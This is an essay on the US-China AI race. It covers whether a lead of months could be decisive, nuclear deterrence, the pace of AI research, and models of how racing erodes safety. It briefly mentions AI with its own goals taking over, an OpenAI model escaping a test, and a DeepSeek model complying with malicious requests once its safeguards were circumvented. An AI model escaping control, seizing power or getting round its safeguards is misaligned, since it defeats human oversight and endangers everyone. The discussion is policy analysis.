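Finally, the leader would act before its rival caught up. Aschenbrenner thinks it could leave even a nuclear-armed country helpless by locating its quietest submarines, sabotaging its missiles with swarms of mouse-sized drones and shooting down any that were left.

The comparison with the Gulf War depends on how fast military technology advances. A century of progress in ten years is ten times the normal rate. At that rate, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which matches the coalition's advantage, but a lead of six months equals only five years. For a six-month lead to equal 20 years, both the design and production of new weapons would have to advance 40 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner argues that a shorter lead could still be enough, because the first superintelligent systems might disable a rival's forces by hacking, without waiting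 for factories to build new weapons.

Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, goes further and warns that if you have fallen behind in AI, "it's impossible for you to ever catch up" (quoted in Thiessen, 2026, *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column). During the Cold War, the US could have closed a gap in missiles by building more of them. AI is different, on this view, because better AI builds better AI, so the leading country also improves faster. Anduril sells autonomous weapons and benefits from the fear of falling behind, but simple arithmetic is enough to check the reasoning.

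### What six months amounts to

Suppose that AI capability doubles every T months. A country that is L months ahead then has 2^(L/T) times the capability of its rival.

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a six-month lead | Ratio with a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 3.5 months | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 1 month | 64 | 512 |

The two middle rows correspond to real measurements. METR first estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the revised estimates, gives a figure of about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 onwards. Halving the doubling time squares the ratio, so 1.8 becomes 3.3. Nobody knows how to convert task length into military strength, and a model that can handle tasks three times as long would not make an army three times as strong. Still, people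 who expect different doubling times can reasonably disagree about whether the same six-month lead matters.

Now suppose that two rivals differ only in their starting dates. If the leader's capability in month t is C(t), the follower's is C(t − 6), so the follower reaches every level six months after the leader, whatever the shape of C. While capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to a month, that ratio will reach 64 after six months. But the follower's AI then begins to improve itself just as fast, so the ratio stops growing. Once progress slows, perhaps because the easy discoveries have run out, the ratio shrinks. With the doubling time back at a year, it would return to 1.4 within six months.

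Brose's claim is therefore wrong for two equal rivals who leave each other alone. The follower's AI cannot match the leader's current AI, but it only has to match what the leader had six months ago to keep the gap from growing. Explosive progress gives the leader a huge advantage for a limited time. A permanent lead also requires either greater resources or an attack on the other side's program while the advantage lasts.

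### Pulling away or blocking the rival

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, argues that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this advantage compounds into a durable lead in AI. Anthropic thinks the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months with stricter limits on chips and distillation.

Parrack's estimate that a leading American laboratory works 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one gives a similar result. Suppose the American laboratory automates its research six months before the Chinese one and then needs another 12 months to reach superintelligence. The Chinese laboratory would need nearly 23 months to do the same, so the gap would grow from six months to almost 17.

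The China argument is about the reverse case, in which the US slows down and China takes the lead. If China automated its research six months before the US, and the US then dropped its restraint, the US could still finish first. At the same speeds as before, it would reach superintelligence 18 months after China had automated its research, while China would take nearly 23 months. The real margin would be smaller because the US would start with weaker models, and there would be no margin if the US kept its restraint. Even so, the mechanism that could make an American lead permanent works against a Chinese lead for as long as the US has far more chips.

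A country that led in models but was short of chips might instead try to block its rival, for instance by hacking data centers or ruining training runs. But the follower can do this too, and has at least as much reason to. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a prediction by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would sabotage any rival's race to superintelligence, a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If they are right, a country close to superintelligence might be stopped before reaching it. However, the follower would have to know how close the leader was, and a company can hide that by not releasing its best models.

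Some people who want the US to stay ahead do not think the race has an end. Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races, which have a finish line and a permanent winner, from indefinite ones, which have neither. The naval race before the First World War was indefinite. If Britain built one dreadnought battleship, Germany could build two, and neither country gained a lead that the other could not reverse. Prasad and Welch consider AI an indefinite race too, and Anthropic also warns that the word "race" can give a false impression of a finish line. Prasad, Welch and Anthropic still have good reasons for wanting the US ahead. But if a country can win back a lost lead, losing it is only a setback, and Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter is too strong.

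### Leaks and adoption

Aschenbrenner's third step requires the leader to keep its advantage long enough to use it, but AI discoveries have seldom stayed secret for long. A 2025 opinion article in the Daily Caller concludes from DeepSeek's distillation that OpenAI's approach of innovating first will fail against China. It argues that size matters more than speed because the contest is a fight rather than a race. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a 2025 newsletter essay, calls the American lead "fragile" for similar reasons and doubts that being first will prove decisive.

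Leaks shorten a lead but don't necessarily eliminate it. If capability doubled every month and secrets took three months to get out, the leader would still be eight times ahead. A company can slow the leaks by keeping its best models to itself, but this doesn't prevent theft, which is why Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to improve their security.

If China took the lead, leaks would help the United States. American laboratories could learn from Chinese models much as Chinese laboratories now learn from American ones, and this would be especially easy if Chinese companies kept publishing their weights. Anthropic thinks some of those companies have already begun keeping their best models proprietary. Secrecy would make the leading Chinese models harder to copy, but leaks would still give the United States another way to catch up.

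Another objection is that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. According to Prasad and Welch, Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University, argues that great powers must harness general-purpose technologies if they want global dominance. These are technologies, like electricity, that are useful in almost every industry. McDonald and Burrows similarly call the ability to deploy AI at scale "the real tiebreaker" in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an article for the Stimson Center, a think tank.

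The Second World War supports this view. Prasad and Welch quote the economic historian Mark Harrison, who found that German and Japanese forces did better in the early fighting but that the Allies' larger economies eventually overwhelmed them. America's big car industry, for example, helped it to produce tanks and planes. Prasad and Welch use this history to argue that the US must not fall behind in AI, but it fits Ding's argument better, because the Allies' industrial capacity overcame their enemies' early military advantage.

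Someone who thinks a lead would be decisive can reply that very capable AI would design the factories, run the robots and rewrite the software needed for its own adoption. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new military capability, such as better control of drone swarms, within weeks of having it. This is believable for software but much less so for anything that requires new machines or retrained soldiers. Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster than democracies do.

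If adoption decides who dominates, limits on frontier research matter less than the China argument assumes. China's best claim to being ahead is in factories and robots, and faster research at American laboratories would not necessarily change that. Rules that discouraged American businesses from using AI would then be the bigger concern.

### Nuclear deterrence

Even a country that kept its lead and used AI everywhere might be unable to dictate to a rival with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue this in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the US cannot force Russia to give way on the issues Russia cares about most. Russia can resist because it has a second-strike capability, meaning it could hit back after absorbing a nuclear attack. To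 remove that capability, an attacker would have to destroy all of Russia's weapons at once, cut the communications that launch them, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

AI could help with all of this. It might find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, pick out missile trucks in satellite images or hack into command networks. But many of the obstacles are physical. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. A single submarine that escaped might carry 200 warheads. Trucks can hide under netting or among decoys, neither of which requires advanced technology. The US has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defenses that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either, because British submarines carry sealed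 letters from the prime minister that may order it if Britain has been destroyed.

The attacker would also need near-perfect results on the first attempt, with no rehearsal. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99 percent, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each launcher.

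Nuclear strategists disagree about whether the attack would have to destroy all of the enemy's weapons. Most academics in the field think that destroying nine tenths of them would achieve little, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the attacker's country. The US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, a large but imperfect advantage would still make a country's threats more believable.

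Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that a fast takeoff could change their answer. Deterrence has survived for decades partly because each side has had time to respond to the other's improvements. If AI improved faster than armed forces could adapt, a country might become vulnerable for a time. It might not notice, since its rival could get much better at interpreting the satellite data it already collects without deploying anything new that others could see. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large AI lead could make it possible to disarm a nuclear power without devastating retaliation.

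But AI can also help the side that is hiding its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" by making deception more effective. And a president would have to stake the country's survival on the untested assumption that an AI system had found every weapon. For several years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

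The relevant question for the China argument is whether China could disarm the US, which would be especially difficult because American submarines sail straight into open ocean from two coasts. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow gaps, such as the one between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the US Navy became quite good at tracking them in the Cold War as a result. Deterrence is therefore a good answer to the fear that China would come to rule the US. It is a weaker answer to the fear for Taiwan, because a country's threat to start a nuclear war is less believable when its own territory is not at stake.

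### Power without obedience

Countries with overwhelming superiority have often failed to get the political results they wanted. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure but could not secure the governments it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. That example is weak, as he partly admits, because outsiders have little to gain there and have not tried very hard.

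Both sides can cite Iraq. Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 war, in which the coalition destroyed much of the Iraqi army in days, as his model of a decisive advantage. After 2003 the US had at least as great an advantage over Iraq but could not get the political outcome it wanted, which shows that superior technology can defeat an army without making the population obey.

One reply is that a country could dominate others without governing them. If China could disable American weapons and shut down American AI projects at will, it would have decisive power without occupying the US. Another reply is that past occupiers depended on soldiers, police and informers, who can be frightened or refuse orders. Aschenbrenner expects robots loyal to a single leader to remove that weakness, and Anthropic makes a similar point about domestic repression. An occupier with AI might therefore succeed where the US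 failed in Afghanistan. But policing a foreign country would take an enormous number of machines, and a lead of a few months in model capability would not supply them.

### Has 2026 made a decisive lead more likely?

Most of these objections weaken as AI research speeds up, because secrets have less time to leak and rivals less time to adapt. There was little evidence of a speed-up until this autumn. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa used Anthropic's figures on its staff's code output to infer that AI had plausibly more than doubled what an individual researcher there could do. METR's *Notes* summarizes the calculation. His estimate is weak evidence of how much faster the models themselves were improving.

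For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's computing, staffing, and data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively concluded that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

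The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the finding and have to trust METR's judgment. The finding is still credible because METR has a good record and was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

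For overall AI progress to double in speed, researchers' work must speed up by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Part of AI progress comes from adding chips, which AI has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms require both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the algorithmic gain, or about four to nine times. It must speed up further because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, therefore estimates that labor is currently sped up around ten times, though this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of 12 times.

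Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which surprised many forecasters. Less than three months earlier, using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4 percent. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Their simple extrapolations mostly point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the extrapolations rely on data from Anthropic.

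OpenAI has published figures that seem even more dramatic. They track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it solved the problem, the gains from two years of human research came all at once, a catch-up that would not repeat.

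Loss is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of later training by reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on that later stage at all. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason step by step, so new training methods can speed up progress without automated researchers. OpenAI's curve therefore adds less to the case than METR's study does.

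Together these findings make the first step of Aschenbrenner's argument much more believable than it was a year ago. But doubling the pace only squares the capability ratio that a given lead produces. If capability used to double every seven months and now doubles every 3.5, the ratio from a six-month lead has risen from 1.8 to 3.3, still far below 64. Reaching 64 would take almost two more doublings of the pace. Cotra and the AI Futures Project think something like this could happen within about a year, and anyone who agrees should give the decisiveness premise much more weight.

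The evidence for the later steps has changed much less. The best test so far of whether a new ability overwhelms a rival may be Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. It can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. One Chinese analyst complained that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Yet the model's best-known early effect was defensive: it helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. The first country to get such a model can use it to attack, but can also use it to repair its own systems before its rival catches up.

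The new evidence may also matter more for intelligence agencies than for public debate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is visible when unreleased models are included. If a Chinese laboratory sped up in the same way, the US government might not find out until it was well ahead.

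China would probably take longer than an American company to build a decisive lead. If its laboratories overtook a halted American industry and advanced at a fifth of the old American pace, their AI's capability would double every 17.5 months instead of every 3.5. A six-month lead would then make China's AI only about 1.3 times as capable as America's. This estimate would no longer hold if China automated its own AI research or stole an American system that could do the work. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal at least the training recipe if an American company built such a system soon.

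## Would Chinese leadership be worse than the risks of racing?

A decisive Chinese lead could be a disaster, but racing to prevent it could still be a mistake, because racing only reduces the chance of that lead and makes other disasters more likely. The comparison premise is true only if racing prevents more expected harm than it adds. Evidence that China's government is brutal helps to show how bad its leadership would be, but not how much racing would reduce the chance of it or what new dangers racing would create.

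Mateusz also argues in *Counter considerations on AI arms races* that supporters of a race have to show that the US would end up better off than under some other strategy. Ending up better off than China is not enough, because an arms race can give one country more power over its rival and still leave both worse off than before.

People who reject restraint because of China must show that Chinese leadership would be worse than the risks of racing, since their argument depends on that claim. Even if they fail, supporters of a particular limit must still show that it makes AI safer. How much opponents must prove depends on the limit. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as acting mainly to get powerful AI before anyone else. A company that opposes a reporting rule may not want to race in this sense, and the only risk to weigh against its position is the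 danger that the rule would have prevented.

### What each side fears

Anthropic fears that AI could let governments repress people without depending on human police and informers. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring, and China exports such tools to other autocratic governments. Anthropic also fears that China could use AI to coerce other countries. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

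In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's main fear is that such a government would last forever. Obedient robots and AI that checked every citizen for disloyalty could protect it from the coups and rebellions that threatened past dictators.

Only some of these harms depend on who leads. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds it strange that Amodei wants to arm the US against Chinese AI while conceding that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. Their suffering matters as much as anyone's, but their government can repress them with models some months behind the best. An American lead might delay the worst tools without preventing them. Coercion of other countries depends much more on China being ahead.

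On the other side, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI with goals of its own takes over.
- Someone uses obedient AI to seize control of the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival's project.
- One disruption follows another until society collapses.
- Competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until they no longer control the outcome.

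Solving alignment would remove only the first danger on the list. Hyams (2026), who sits on the board of a political action committee that supports AI guardrails, calls the China argument "a self-serving con" in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*. Hyams adds harms that are already under way, including lost jobs, disinformation and damage to children's mental health. But AI would do some of this damage even if it were developed more slowly, so only the harm that racing adds belongs in the comparison.

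| Harm | Probable effect of an American race |
|---|---|
| Repression inside China | Small, since China can use AI without leading |
| Chinese coercion of other countries | Less likely, if the US stays ahead |
| Lasting autocracy | A Chinese one less likely, an American one more likely |
| Loss of control | More likely |
| War to stop a rival's project | More likely |

Many people fear both Chinese leadership in AI and the risks of racing to prevent it. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reports Amodei's view that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. That is a reasonable aim, but it gives no guidance on what to do if moving more safely would mean losing the lead.

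### The Manhattan trap

Someone who believes that AI will give one country decisive power has a strong reason to want that country to be the US. In "The Manhattan Trap", Katzke and Futerman accept that belief for the sake of argument and show that, if it is true, racing is also more dangerous.

An AI able to defeat every other country's military and AI systems could probably defeat its own country's too. The more powerful the AI, the worse it would be to lose control of it. Developing it fast enough to gain a decisive lead would also make it harder to control, because methods that worked on weaker systems might fail before researchers could replace them.

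Better secrecy would not remove a rival's reason to attack first. If Chinese spies could steal the research, China would keep pace and the US would gain no decisive lead. If they couldn't, Beijing would have more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the US to avoid a serious risk of war:

- China does not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it is not racing to build it, and the US has no need to race either.
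- The US hides how close it is. This would be hard, because the project would need enormous data centers and a great deal of electricity.
- China thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and neither country has time to spare for safety.

Even if the US avoided war and kept control of its AI, the few people in charge of that AI could use it to seize power. They might be a company's leaders or national security officials, and they would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. An AI that obeyed its operators would not refuse to take part in a coup, as soldiers can. A race makes this danger worse because the project would have to move quickly and in secret.

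Supporters of racing therefore can't claim that the lead is more decisive without also implying that a race is more dangerous. In terms of the earlier inequality, raising d usually raises r. But it may also raise H, since a China with irresistible AI could dominate other countries more completely and for longer. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control, so they do not show that the added danger outweighs the added threat from China. The trap also doesn't apply to someone who wants only a general technological advantage. But anyone who argues that AI would give China an irresistible weapon can't easily treat it as a normal industry in America.

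The risk of attack is the most doubtful part of the trap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons why a government might not attack a rival's project. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centers over work that looks harmless. But the paper also notes that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that an attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI visibly improves itself. Aschenbrenner, who wants the US to race, agrees that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". *Please Don’t Win the AI Race* argues that winning would end in catastrophe even if American superintelligence were certain to stay obedient and in good hands, and asks Americans to imagine how they would feel if China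 were ahead.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer to hold back together. In their illustrative scoring, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p scores an average of 10p by holding back and 2p + (1 − p) by racing, so it should hold back if p is more than 1/9. That would make a treaty worthwhile even with imperfect inspections. But the result depends on the low score for racing alone. If that score were 11 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice however likely the rival was to hold back. Someone who thinks the winner could control its AI and avoid a war would choose a score closer to 11.

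### How close rivals take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

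Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore represents each team's own judgment of whether a rival's leadership would be worse than the risks.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it about that probability of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower does better by cutting corners whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower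 a reason to cut corners is Δ/e. At that level, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead cuts it to 40 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in this calculation only the follower's matters, because the follower decides whether to gamble. If the US is ahead, how careful it can be depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory. American leaders who promise to dominate the world with AI may therefore give up some of the safety their lead would provide.

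What the teams know also matters. The next table applies the model's formulas to two teams. When µ is 2, differences in skill can count for twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| µ | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
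| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The danger is lowest when teams know neither their own position nor their rival's, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has more reason to take risks. Knowing both positions usually raises the danger further, but in the second row it lowers it, because a weak team can see that its rival is weak too.

This suggests a drawback to the public accounts of computing that Larsen and Dean propose, which would show Chinese laboratories how close they were. But the model leaves out agreements, and two governments that wanted to slow down together would need that kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

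The model also leaves out copying and war, and it assumes that one team wins permanently, so its percentages are not forecasts. Its main result, that close rivals take more risks, is easier to believe. Anthropic expects the same of real laboratories, and adds that governments would hesitate to pass safety rules in a close race.

This strengthens Goldstein and Salib's case in Lawfare for an agreement between evenly matched rivals. But a rival evenly matched with the US also has the most to gain from suddenly speeding up, so an agreement would be hardest to keep when both countries most needed it.

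### Does a lead buy safety?

If close races are dangerous, a large lead should help. Aschenbrenner thinks the difference between a two-year and a two-month lead could decide whether superintelligence goes well. A two-month lead would force the US to rush through an intelligence explosion, while a two-year lead would let it pause for six months partway through or move much of its compute to safety research. Once China saw it was going to lose, the US could offer it peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for accepting safety rules.

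A country with a lead has this freedom regardless of how it gained the lead. The claim that a lead improves safety therefore supports racing only if chip controls and better security can't produce a large enough lead and moving faster would make up the difference.

Suppose both countries would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months at their normal pace. If the US doubled its speed, it would get there in 12 months and could then stop for another 12 before China arrived. It would still have 24 months for safety research, with the advantage of much more advanced models to study for the last 12. But faster American progress would give Chinese laboratories better models to copy, and it might frighten Beijing into speeding up. If China then arrived after 16 months, the US could stop for only four, and would have 16 months in total for safety research instead of 24.

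Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why those lost months matter. When development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one arrives. They also use a simple model of Carlsmith's, in which a developer stays safe as long as its AI is no more capable than the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that the AI is about to pass that level, but this helps only if the developer can stop. Much safety research consists of such tests, and a country determined to win would have to ignore some of the results.

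Supporters of racing can reply that researchers need advanced AI to make progress on alignment, both as something to study and as an assistant, so slowing down would also slow safety research. This is a good reply for technical work. But Congress can't pass laws faster just because models improve faster, and governments still need time to negotiate agreements that would prevent a war.

A country also has to decide what to do with its lead, a question *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* puts to people who want to race. If the US builds AGI a year or two before China and then stands by while China catches up, it has gained very little. Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts this would work, because the US would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow the government without intolerable consequences.

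### When it matters who wins

An AI that escaped human control would be equally dangerous to Americans whether it came from San Francisco or Hangzhou. If losing control would harm everyone equally, the nationality of the race's winner matters only when the winner keeps control of its AI.

In an invented example, losing control of AI scores 0, American AI under control scores 100, and Chinese AI under control scores 40. The US has a 60 percent chance of developing the AI first if it holds back and a 90 percent chance if it races. Leaving out the risk of losing control, restraint scores 76 and racing scores 94. The next table multiplies those scores by the chance of staying in control, which is the same whichever country wins.

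| Risk of losing control | Score with restraint | Score with racing | Racing is better if Chinese AI under control scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, or 10 with racing | 72 | 85 | Less than 83 |
| 20 percent, or 40 with racing | 61 | 56 | Less than 23 |
| 80 percent, or 90 with racing | 15 | 9 | Less than −43, far worse than losing control |

If control is easy, racing is the better choice unless Chinese leadership would be almost as good as American leadership. Restraint is better if control is very hard, even for someone who thinks Chinese leadership would be as bad as extinction. People's views of the Chinese government affect the choice mainly in the middle row of the table. Two people with the same view of that government can therefore disagree about racing because one expects AI to be much harder to control.

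The paper on the triple risk quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. In the middle row, an official who rated Chinese leadership at 0 would accept an increase of 20 percentage points.

### If the other side is less careful

The winner's nationality would matter more if one country's developers were more likely to lose control of their AI. Anthropic gives some evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful. In 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any results of safety tests. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese laboratories also release many models openly, so anyone can strip out the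 safeguards.

This is good evidence about misuse but weaker evidence about loss of control. A model that refuses to help a criminal may still escape from a test, as OpenAI's did. Chinese laboratories would also have to be much less careful than American ones to change the result. In the middle row of the example, racing becomes the better choice only if Chinese AI is at least about 37 percentage points more likely than American AI to escape.

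China's government might also be quicker to stop AI development. *China won't win the AI race* considers the possibility that a party obsessed with holding power would see superintelligence as something like an invasion. The government is already closely involved in China's AI companies, whereas Washington is reluctant to interfere in private business. But Chinese officials might hide problems to avoid blame, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl, and the state has punished people for reporting real dangers. Leaders who wanted to stop might therefore hear about the danger too late.

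Pausing can be a country's best choice even when its rival is reckless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* studies a game in which a race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe can be much worse than losing to the other country. If the leading country is far enough ahead and fears catastrophe enough, it does best to pause even while the follower races, accepting a small chance of defeat to avoid causing the disaster itself. If the two countries are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear catastrophe, both race.

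Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In their scoring, a country gets 0 if it alone holds back and 1 if both race, so racing is slightly better. But they note that human extinction may be far worse than a rival's domination. If that lowered the score for both racing below 0, holding back would be better even against a rival certain to race.

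### Who would control the AI?

If people do stay in control of AI, the comparison depends on what each government would do with its power. Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants societies to be able to correct their mistakes. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance, but only if the US stayed democratic. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* thinks it naive to assume that "democracy", rather than whoever held power at the time, would control American superintelligence.

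Amodei shares some of this worry. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and his main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

China's one-party state has fewer checks on its leaders today, but the relevant comparison is between the two governments as they would be after gaining this power. A fast, secret American race would leave Congress and the courts little time to decide who should hold that power.
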